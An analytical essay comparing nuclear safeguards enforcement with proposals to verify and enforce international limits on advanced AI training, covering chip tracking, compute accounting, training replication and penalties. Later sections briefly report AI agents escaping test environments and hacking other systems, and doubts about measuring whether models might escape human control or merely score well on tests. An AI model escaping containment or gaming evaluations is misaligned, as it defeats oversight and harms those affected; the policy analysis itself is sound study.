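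An episode from 1981 fits both accounts. The IAEA's Director General told the Board that his inspectors could no longer verify that no fuel was being diverted from one power reactor in India and another in Pakistan. Neither country had joined the NPT, and the safeguards covered only particular plants. According to Findlay, both governments gave way to political pressure and accepted better safeguards, and by the following year inspectors could verify this again. Persuasion had worked without a finding of non-compliance or sanctions. But both countries had complied with a shallow obligation that left them free to make weapons material elsewhere. They never accepted a deeper one, and both went on to build nuclear arsenals.

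The NPT requires little change from most of its members, which have never wanted a bomb, and a great deal from the few that have. Help and persuasion suit the larger group, and treating every faulty set of nuclear accounts as a sign of a secret weapons program would waste effort. For the smaller group, Downs and his colleagues make the better argument, but their remedy of punishment looks incomplete. Punishment alone did not bring any of the governments compared here into lasting compliance. The limits that held for a few years combined pressure with a reward for accepting them.

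### Should the response be automatic?

Goldschmidt wanted to settle the response before anyone knew which country it would apply to. Besides his proposal on withdrawal from the NPT, he suggested that the Council adopt a standing resolution under Chapter VII that would apply only to states the IAEA finds in non-compliance. Any such state that did not cooperate fully would have to suspend uranium enrichment and plutonium separation until it had resolved the matter.

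Such a rule could have placed Iran under a binding order in September 2005 to stop enriching, ten months before the Council issued one. Iran would also have found it harder to claim that the Council had singled it out. But Iran ignored the order it received in 2006, and there is little reason to think it would have obeyed an earlier one. Goldschmidt's resolution would make the demand automatic, but penalizing a state for defying it would still require a vote that any permanent member could veto.

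Automatic consequences would also move the dispute to the Board in Vienna, where governors who opposed the consequences would vote against the finding. In 2005 the Europeans won support for a finding against Iran only by dropping the report to the Security Council from their draft, a compromise that would have been impossible under an automatic rule. China and Russia would have another objection, since a Board majority could impose a duty that they can now block.

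Goldschmidt proposed a similar rule for the Board. Any special report on a country's safeguards problems would count as a report of non-compliance unless the Director General explicitly wrote otherwise. He also wanted the Board to go back and make findings against South Korea and Egypt, then report them to the Council for information. He answered the worry that IAEA staff would hide awkward cases in their annual report instead by arguing that they could not risk missing the first signs of a weapons programme.

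Findlay objects that reopening the two old cases would be too much like trying a country twice for the same offence, and that a Director General could avoid the rule by writing that a case was not one of non-compliance. He thinks the Board needs discretion because the hard cases are ambiguous. In 2009, an international commission on nuclear disarmament proposed that the IAEA apply only technical criteria and leave political consequences to the Security Council. Findlay calls this "ill-judged" because governors in Vienna know more about safeguards than diplomats in New York.

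Like Goldschmidt, Findlay wants the Board to report every case of non-compliance to the Security Council, if only for information. Goldschmidt, for his part, accepts that the Board may decide that a breach does not warrant a formal finding. It makes sense to make reports automatic and decide on any punishment case by case. A routine report would carry less stigma, and a government could no longer bargain over whether the Council heard about its breach. Libya's experience suggests that such a report need not harm a cooperative country. The Board would still have to agree that there had been a breach, and in June 2025 sixteen of its 35 members did not vote to find one.

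## What inspectors could establish under an agreement on advanced AI

No international agreement yet limits how powerful an AI system a country may build, so no inspector has had to prove a breach. But researchers have worked out in some detail what evidence governments might have when they voted on one.

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, computers adjust these weights repeatedly as they process text and other data. Training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months in data centres. The developer then runs the finished model to answer users' requests, which is called inference. Researchers measure both training and inference in compute, the number of arithmetic operations the chips carry out.

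*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides the inspectors' job into checking the work a state declares and looking for work it doesn't. For declared work, inspectors would check that the state did it as described and that the resulting models have the properties the rules require. They would also check that known data centres did no undeclared work and that the state has no hidden data centres.

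### Three possible rules

| Possible rule | What a state could declare | What inspectors could measure or inspect | What they could hardly establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cap on training compute | Its chips, their locations, and the operations used in each large training run | The number of chips, their power use and network traffic, and samples of the declared work | Whether the state trained a model on chips it never declared |
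| A ban on certain kinds of training or research | Its projects, with their code and data | Samples of the code and data, and what staff say in interviews | Small experiments, and the purpose of work that also has permitted uses |
| Required safety tests | Which model it tested, how, and with what result | Whether the model in use is the one it tested, and whether the tests give the same result again | Whether a model that passes is safe |

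Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, favour a cap because operations, unlike danger, can be counted. One of them works for PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful systems. The group notes that proposals often use a threshold of 10^25 operations. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, drafted an agreement that combines the first two rules. Under it, a coalition led by the US and China would restrict both the scale of training and dangerous research.

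Inspectors would find it much harder to enforce limits on research than limits on the scale of AI projects. Baker and colleagues confine their proposals to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, but a banned experiment might need only a few dozen chips. As with biological weapons, inspectors would also have to judge what the work was for.

### Finding the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than hunting for secret data centres. Secret data centres may be hard to detect, and a state could spread one training run across several ordinary ones, but advanced chips come through a narrow supply chain that governments could monitor. A registry could list each chip as it left the factory and record every later sale or move. Inspectors could then count the chips in a data centre, compare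 the total with the registry, and install cameras to check that no chips were removed.

Inspectors could start doing this now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as "currently deployable", though it takes a lot of labour and leaves gaps between visits. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) also rates live video tours directed by an auditor as relatively established, but describes audits of rented cloud computing power as novel.

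Between visits, a chip could help inspectors verify its location. Servers in known places would send it a signal and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometres from the server. The reply carries a digital signature made with a secret key inside the chip. If a state extracted the key, it could move the chip and leave another device to reply in its place.

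CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from a research centre at Georgetown University, considers such signals, backed by physical inspections, the most practical way to locate chips under American export controls. It also warns that the method has significant shortcomings. According to CSET, smugglers are indisputably diverting chips to China and other unauthorised countries, in unknown quantities. A registry opened now would therefore be incomplete from the start.

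### Checking what the chips did

Inspectors could work out how much computing a state could do by counting its chips. Power meters would help them estimate how much it had done, since busy chips draw far more electricity than idle ones. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could reliably separate training from inference by power use alone if a well-resourced state wanted to disguise one as the other.

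Limits on network connections seem more promising. In a large training run, chips constantly exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a model answering questions mostly sends out text. Inspectors could let a group of 128 chips communicate freely among themselves but restrict the group's connection to the outside. The group could still serve users, but it could not efficiently join a larger training run. This would probably need only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to see any code.

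To test a declaration about a training run, inspectors could repeat part of the training. Developers save copies of the weights as training proceeds. An inspector would pick a stretch of the run at random, load the copy saved at its start, run the declared code on the declared data, and check whether the result matched the next saved copy. Small numerical differences can arise even in honest work, so inspectors would have to allow some tolerance, which a cheat might exploit. They would also need a computer that both sides trusted not to leak the weights. Baker and colleagues list building such a computer as an unsolved problem, along with detecting code and data designed to fool this kind of check.

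Repeating the work is of little use if the state can rewrite its records first. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that would intercept all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. It would compute a hash for each piece of traffic. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. Inspectors would keep the hashes and the operator would keep the data. Inspectors could later pick any hash and have the operator send the matching data to a secure facility for checking.

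If a fraction p of the records are false and inspectors check k records at random, their chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With 3,200 checks, that chance is 96 per cent if one record in a thousand is false, but about 0.3 per cent if one in a million is. Sampling could therefore expose large-scale falsification but would probably miss the few false records needed to hide a brief experiment.

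The device exists only as a design, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. It would not directly stop forbidden work inside the data centre, but it would make it harder to send the results out unnoticed if inspectors also watched the building for other connections.

Chips could also log their own activity through built-in security features. Baker and colleagues think this could give inspectors the clearest view, but a state would have to trust the chips' suppliers, and owners might have to replace many existing chips. Another option is to attach a secure processor to each chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. In late 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years.

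By 2026 some of this equipment had reached the prototype stage. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, from the hardware company Amodo, describes two projects. Amodo is building a pilot system for repeating declared work, with network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification devices and publishes the results, including failures. Such testing is sensible because the descriptions of both projects come from companies that develop the technology. Verifying one rack is also much easier than verifying a data centre with tens of thousands of chips when a government is determined to cheat.

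### Thirty missing days

The following example is invented. A data centre has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second. Chips never reach their full speed for long, so assume that they achieve 40 per cent of it on average. A day has 86,400 seconds, so in 90 days the data centre performs:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 operations

The operator's records cover only 60 of those days. The other 30 leave a gap of:

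10,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 30 × 86,400 ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 operations

Under a cap of 10^25 operations, the missing month is just long enough to hide a forbidden training run.

Nuclear inspectors deal with similar gaps, which they call material unaccounted for. Diversion can cause them, but so can bad bookkeeping, material stuck in pipes or ordinary measurement error. If a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, its accounts could be out by 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, even if none had been diverted. Errors in counting compute would also grow with the amount being measured. A country with a million of these chips would perform about 3.1 × 10^27 operations in 90 days, and 1 per cent of that is three times the cap.

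The missing month might have an innocent cause, such as a logging fault, repairs or a customer with a confidential contract. The size of the gap also depends on the assumption that the chips averaged 40 per cent of full speed. At 20 per cent, the gap would be half the cap, and at 60 per cent it would be about one and a half times the cap.

If the accounts are right, missing plutonium must be somewhere, but missing computing operations may never have taken place, because the chips may have been idle. Inspectors would therefore start with the electricity records. If the chips drew almost no power during the month in question, idleness explains the gap. If they drew a lot of power all month, the inspectors would know that the data centre did a great deal of undeclared work, but not whether it was forbidden training, permitted inference or something unrelated to AI.

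They would then have to ask for the code and any saved weights, and ask to interview the staff. A refusal would be easier to prove than a forbidden training run, just as North Korea's refusal was easier to prove than the suspected violation. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could make refusal itself a breach, or let governments presume that a state that refused had something to hide.

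### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

A state that surrendered a forbidden AI model could keep a copy, and inspectors would have no direct way to rule that out. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Copying it leaves the original in place, so a later inspection would find nothing missing. Inspectors have had more to work with in nuclear cases. Blix's inspectors in North Korea could look for the bulky waste that plutonium separation leaves behind, and Libya could not keep the centrifuge parts it handed over.

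Software also has nothing like the americium that inspectors used to date North Korea's plutonium. Anyone who controls a computer can change the date on a file. Repeating a stretch of training is the nearest substitute, but it tests only the history the developer supplied. The hashes from a network device would help date recorded traffic if inspectors had installed the device beforehand.

A compute cap would also become less effective over time. It takes about as much plutonium to make a bomb now as it did when the IAEA began inspecting, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If they halved the amount needed every year, then after three years 10^25 operations would achieve what once took 8 × 10^25, and a state could obey the cap while building something far more capable than the cap was meant to allow. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert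 panel lower the cap when a model matches earlier performance with less compute. But a lower cap would bring more and smaller data centres under inspection, and each would have more permitted uses.

In some respects AI would be easier to monitor than nuclear material. Many countries have uranium ore, but very few companies can make the most advanced chips. A large data centre also needs an electricity supply that is hard to hide. These advantages help most in detecting large training runs, and least in detecting research on a few chips or the theft of a finished model.

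### People who know about the work

Inspectors would therefore rely heavily on what people tell them to find small or hidden projects. Baker and colleagues think that interviews and whistleblower programmes could reveal breaches of almost any rule, and that governments could set them up with little preparation. The Soviet biological weapons programme ran for well over a decade before a defector exposed it, although inspectors had no access to it during those years.

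How well such programmes work depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie. Interviews would be of little use if a state could punish staff who talked, so an agreement might need something like the Security Council's 2002 provision that let inspectors interview Iraqis abroad and help their families leave with them. A secret AI project may also need fewer people as AI systems do more of the work. Scher and Thiergart suggest designing those systems to refuse to help violate international agreements. They think a few years of research would probably make this feasible for 2024's systems, but that it may be extremely difficult for more capable ones.

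### What a safety test would prove

If an agreement required a state to test a model before releasing it, inspectors would need evidence that the state had tested the right model, run the test properly, and then released the same model.

A new form of mathematical proof could help with the last of these. Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, introduces a system called FlashProve in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). A developer commits to a particular model in advance, and FlashProve then proves that this model generated a given answer. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help to verify limits on the pace of AI development. FlashProve is an open-source prototype with an overhead of 70 to 95 times, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). With that overhead, inspectors could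 check a sample of answers but hardly all of them.

Inspectors would find it much harder to say what a test result means. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Developers publish scores on standard tests, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests. If so, inspectors could confirm that the right model was tested honestly and scored accurately, and still learn little about the danger.

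Even well-informed reviewers can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic had set one to give early warning of the risks from AI systems that speed up AI research. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates such risks, examined the company's assessment with access to extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 2026 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Such a judgement is a good reason to investigate, but an accused government could easily dispute a finding of breach that rested on it.

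### Evidence that inspectors could not show

How much outside reviewers can establish depends on what a developer lets them see and publish. In October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed what Anthropic had reported about the risk of its models acting against their developers' intentions. The review was a relatively lightweight check because it relied solely on the company's internal report, without the wider access that Anthropic has since described for independent evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

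The following month, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted from that report most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. But it wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outside readers cannot check which one fits best.

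Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that Anthropic has given METR researchers the same kind of access to its internal systems as employees have, and that this closer access raises questions about their independence. An international inspectorate would have to satisfy rival governments as well as a company. In 1993, safeguards staff could show the IAEA's Board satellite photographs of North Korean buildings. But AI inspectors might have to ask governments to vote on evidence that only the inspectors had seen, and the accused state could say the inspectors had misread it.

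An inspected state would often have good reasons to keep the evidence secret. An inspector who can read a model's weights may be able to copy them, a risk that inspecting uranium does not carry. Training methods are valuable to competitors, and a data centre may also be used for military work. A registry of chips would show an enemy which buildings to bomb, much as a declaration of Iran's uranium would. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, therefore recommends turning broad aims into concrete claims that each side can check.

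Inspectors could, for example, check only whether a data centre was training a model, using meters and hashes without reading any code. Checks this narrow reveal the least to a spy, but Baker and colleagues expect that states will probably be able to evade the technical ones until engineers make substantial progress.

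## Who would judge and punish a breach of an AI agreement

Even if inspectors proved that the US or China had broken an AI agreement, the UN Security Council could not punish either of them. The two countries lead the world in AI, and each can veto sanctions. The UN Charter requires a country to abstain from votes on the peaceful settlement of its own disputes, but not from votes on sanctions or force.

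The NPT largely avoids this problem because it lets the Council's five permanent members keep their nuclear weapons, so the Council has had to enforce the ban only against other countries. An agreement on advanced AI would have to restrain the US and China above all, since most companies building the most capable systems are based there.

An agreement between the US and China would also have to restrain everyone else. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated that if the US stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. Two governments that had accepted burdensome limits would share a strong interest in stopping a third from overtaking them, but would have much less interest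 in accepting a verdict against themselves.

### Before the Security Council or a treaty body

Suppose electricity meters at the invented data centre show that its 10,000 chips were busy throughout the thirty days missing from its records. That is long enough for them to perform about 10^25 operations, the entire cap. Suppose also that the government refuses to hand over the code or let inspectors interview the staff.

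The Security Council could order the government hosting the data centre to admit inspectors, and impose sanctions if it refused, as long as none of the five permanent members (the US, China, France, Russia and the UK) vetoed the resolution. If the data centre is in the US or China, or in a country that one of them protects, a veto would block the resolution. Inspectors could still publish their findings, which might embarrass the government but would not shut down the data centre.

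In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) compared five security arrangements and warned that relying on the Security Council can end in deadlock, as it did over Syria. They asked which measures an AI body should be able to take by itself, but did not answer the question.

The members of an AI agreement could instead decide by a two-thirds vote, as the OPCW's members did when they suspended Syria's rights. No single country could then block a finding. Whether a finding passed could depend on how the rule treated abstentions. The IAEA's June 2025 finding against Iran had the support of 86 per cent of the governors who voted for or against, but only 54 per cent of the whole Board, so a rule requiring the votes of two-thirds of all members would have prevented it.

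A small country with a suspicious data centre might well lose a vote on whether it had breached the treaty, and with it some of the benefits of membership. The US or China might lose too but could ignore the result, because a treaty body without chips, soldiers or a market of its own could do little more than take away their voting rights. Both governments would foresee this during the negotiations, and it is hard to imagine either signing a treaty that let other countries find it in breach.

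Requiring consensus might persuade states to sign, but it would make the agreement hard to update. Wasil and colleagues give the example of the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 countries coordinate their export controls on arms and on goods with military uses. Russia has used the consensus rule to obstruct changes to the control lists, and the other members have no procedure for expelling it. Lists of restricted AI chips or training methods would go out of date much faster than the Wassenaar lists.

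### Penalties that start without a vote

An AI agreement could use the snapback mechanism from the Iran deal. A penalty would begin thirty days after a member reported a breach, unless the governing body voted to stop it. If the breach involved a data centre in a third country, neither China nor the US could protect an ally by vetoing the penalty.

A snapback rule like the one Iran accepted in 2015 would let either the US or China start a penalty without proving a breach, which would be tempting during a trade dispute. Iran agreed to that lopsided procedure because it badly needed relief from sanctions, and neither the US nor China is under that kind of pressure. Other countries would also have to carry out the penalty, and some might refuse, as China and Russia have refused to recognise the sanctions that snapback restored on Iran.

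Engineers might be able to build the penalty into the chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes chips that slow down or stop unless another party regularly renews their digital certificate. Al Ramiah and colleagues also favour licences that block a forbidden training run in advance, which they compare to payroll tax that an employer withholds before paying wages. Scher and colleagues mention a harsher option, in which the US and China would install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's data centres, but they left it out of their draft agreement.

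With certificates, the data centre in the example would stop work when its current certificate expired, without a vote. But a hacker who stole the signing key could also shut it down, and so could a government that wanted to cripple a rival before a war. Each side would have to rely on the country it trusts least not to do this. The certificates would also do nothing about chips that a country made for itself.

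### Withholding chips, cloud access and markets

Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" date mostly from 2023, when the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, supported the idea. A draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Critics objected that governments did not agree on the danger, that software is not like uranium, and that the IAEA had failed. Belfield replies that testing AI models would produce evidence about the danger, that training them takes vast, visible equipment, and that most assessments of the IAEA are favourable.

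These are fair answers about detection, but they don't settle what such an agency could do to a country it caught. Belfield proposes a separate Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. They could resume exports once the country complied. He argues that the threat would be effective because chips soon become outdated, so a country could not rely on a stockpile. Supply is also highly concentrated. Many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each of the sensitive, export-controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

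This penalty would hurt a third country that imported its chips, but not immediately. The 10,000 chips already in its data centre would keep working, so it could finish the training run that caused the dispute. Smuggling would also reduce the penalty's effect.

The penalty would not work against the US, which controls the chip supply with its allies. It would work poorly against China, because the US already withholds its best chips and has little left to threaten. The US could offer to lift its controls, but that offer loses value as China learns to make its own chips. Chip controls did not come up when Trump and Xi met in May 2026, and MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributes this partly to Beijing feeling less urgency to get relief. Belfield himself thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China.

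Access to rented chips may be the stronger lever. Chinese developers have used Nvidia chips in foreign data centres without importing them. A US rule now requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Unnamed sources cited in The Business Times say the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

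The US restricted chip exports to China without needing a treaty, inspector or vote. But the restriction is not a penalty for breaking an agreement, so China cannot end it by complying with one. Iraq was in a similar position once the US stopped promising to lift sanctions in return for disarmament. To use chips to enforce a deal, Washington would have to be willing to sell them again if China complied.

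The European Union has different leverage because it controls access to its market. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers, The Next Web reported that month. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could owe €1.5 billion. The Commission investigates and decides by itself, and the company can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

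These powers may soon be seriously tested. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such testing. If a company with European customers ran the data centre in the example, the Commission could threaten its revenue, but could do very little if an army ran the centre, because the law does not cover military AI.

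### Letting the other side out of its limits

The simplest and most credible penalty between the US and China is for one to stop observing the limit if the other breaks it. Treaty law already allows this after a material breach, without the agreement of any third government. If the missing month were in a Chinese data centre, the US could start an equally large training run the next day.

Fear of that response would deter a government that values the other side's restraint more than a head start, but not one that expects the head start to be decisive. Carrying out the threat would also restart the race that the agreement was meant to prevent and leave everyone worse off. The threat is barely credible against a small country, because the US and China would hardly give up their own agreement to punish it.

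The START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, had no outside judge. Under START I, a commission of diplomats, military officials and technical experts from both sides usually met several times a year. It worked confidentially and by consensus, and Wasil and colleagues write that the two governments settled disputes through it and other diplomatic channels.

Its successor, New START, fared worse. Russia stopped allowing inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine. The US responded by revoking Russian inspectors' visas. Both countries said they would still keep to the limits on warheads, though neither could now properly check the other. Wasil and colleagues take this as a warning that events elsewhere can wreck a bilateral deal. The US response also shows that a government can answer a breach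 without abandoning every limit. An AI agreement could encourage such restraint by letting the injured side match a violation but not exceed it.

### A draft with deadlines and military force

Scher and colleagues set out who would decide each step and how quickly. Their draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the cap in the example. Inspectors from both the US and China would have to approve any run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations in writing before it began.

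| Step in the draft | Time limit or condition | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to a complaint | 36 hours to acknowledge it and 5 days to explain | The accused country |
| Challenge inspection | Access within 24 hours; at most 20 a year in each country | The Executive Council, by consensus |
| Finding of a violation | No deadline | The Executive Council |
| Extra monitoring, surrender of AI hardware or a call for sanctions | After a finding | The Executive Council |
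| "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes | Credible evidence; a last resort | Any member, with a review by the Council |
| Withdrawal | 12 months' notice, and removal or disabling of large groups of chips | The departing country |

The draft also addresses the problem of proving intent by treating anyone who exceeded the limits without permission as trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Carlson proposed a similar presumption for undeclared nuclear work, but he would let the state rebut it.

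The Executive Council would at first consist only of the US and China, and could act only if both agreed. These vetoes would make it much more like the Security Council than the IAEA's Board, where no member has a veto. Scher and colleagues' comparison with the Board, which they say was their model, is therefore misleading.

If the data centre in the example were Chinese, China would have to approve the inspection before the 24-hour deadline began, and it would have a say in choosing the inspectors. The short deadlines would therefore constrain other countries far more than the US and China, the two that matter most. The draft relies on US and Chinese intelligence agencies to watch each other, and on the threat of Protective Actions, which need no vote beforehand.

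Scher and colleagues reason that governments would use force against such a threat anyway, and that rules might prevent abuse. The attacker would have to publish its reasons, strike only targets connected with dangerous AI, and stop when the threat ended. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

The US seems unlikely to keep that promise if Chinese missiles hit a data centre in Virginia. The draft justifies early action as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and many lawyers reject using it against a threat that is not imminent. Escalation is less likely if the US and China act together against a third country that no great power will defend. Even then, the strikes on Iran, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent, caused inspectors to lose access to the uranium, and a copied AI model would be easier to hide.

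### Speed, sovereignty and the leading companies

Enforcement might be too slow even with these deadlines. At 40 per cent of full speed, the 10,000 chips in the example would pass the draft's limit of 10^24 operations in just under three days, when the accused government would still have two days left to explain itself.

A delay like the fifteen months that the IAEA's Board took to report Iran would also make the limits outdated. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI performance falls by a factor of three each year, so a model that needed 10^25 operations at the time of a finding would need only about 2.5 × 10^24 by the time of the report. Their draft treaty lets the head of its technical staff tighten the limits immediately for thirty days, which would keep the rules current but would not speed up a verdict. The better remedy is to stop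 a forbidden training run before it starts, through licences or on-site inspectors.

But those measures intrude most on national sovereignty. An American company would need a Chinese inspector's signature to train even a fairly modest model. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up the American lead in AI, might leak secrets, and would create surveillance powers that a government could abuse. They answer that superintelligence would concentrate power far more dangerously in whoever controlled it. That is a good reply for readers who expect someone to build superintelligence soon, but readers who doubt it would have to accept definite harms to avoid a speculative one.

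Smaller countries would instead complain that one group of states was deciding what the rest may have. Belfield accepts that his proposed chip agreement could look as unfair as the NPT in this respect, and he names Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as large buyers that might resent it. The agency he proposes would share the benefits of AI in return, much as the IAEA promotes peaceful nuclear energy, but that promise would have to be worth more to these countries than the chips they gave up.

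Limits could also protect the companies that are already ahead. If an agreement stopped larger training runs but left existing models in use, today's leaders would keep the best models and newcomers could not legally overtake them. Belfield argues that rules based on a compute threshold spare small firms, since only a few companies can afford the largest runs. But if governments kept lowering the threshold to keep up with better training methods, the rules would also cover smaller firms, which have far fewer lawyers.

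### What was on the table in 2026

None of the prominent 2026 proposals from people in the AI industry was a treaty. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to ask the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter did not set a limit on that development.

In November Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, outlined American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess risks and accept outside testing, and the government could block dangerous training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". A regulator and courts would enforce such a law, but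 only within American jurisdiction, and China would have to trust what they reported.

The United States and China have agreed to little beyond talks. In May 2026 they decided to open an official dialogue on AI, ending a two-year freeze, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argued that the dialogue should remain a modest exchange of technical practice and not become an arms control negotiation. That would make agreement easier, since neither side would have to accept inspections, but it would not limit what either could build.

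At a Washington summit that September, Trump and Xi added a channel for reporting AI incidents. The official wording in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describes the dialogue as an exchange of views on "risks and benefits". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports no major breakthroughs.

Two months later in Shenzhen, the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). By late November neither side had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans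 in charge of military AI* (2026).

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI, but gave neither any power to inspect or punish. Scher and colleagues describe a hypothetical five-stage path to their proposed agreement. It starts with joint declarations and secure channels like those of 2026, and negotiations on binding limits begin only in the third stage.
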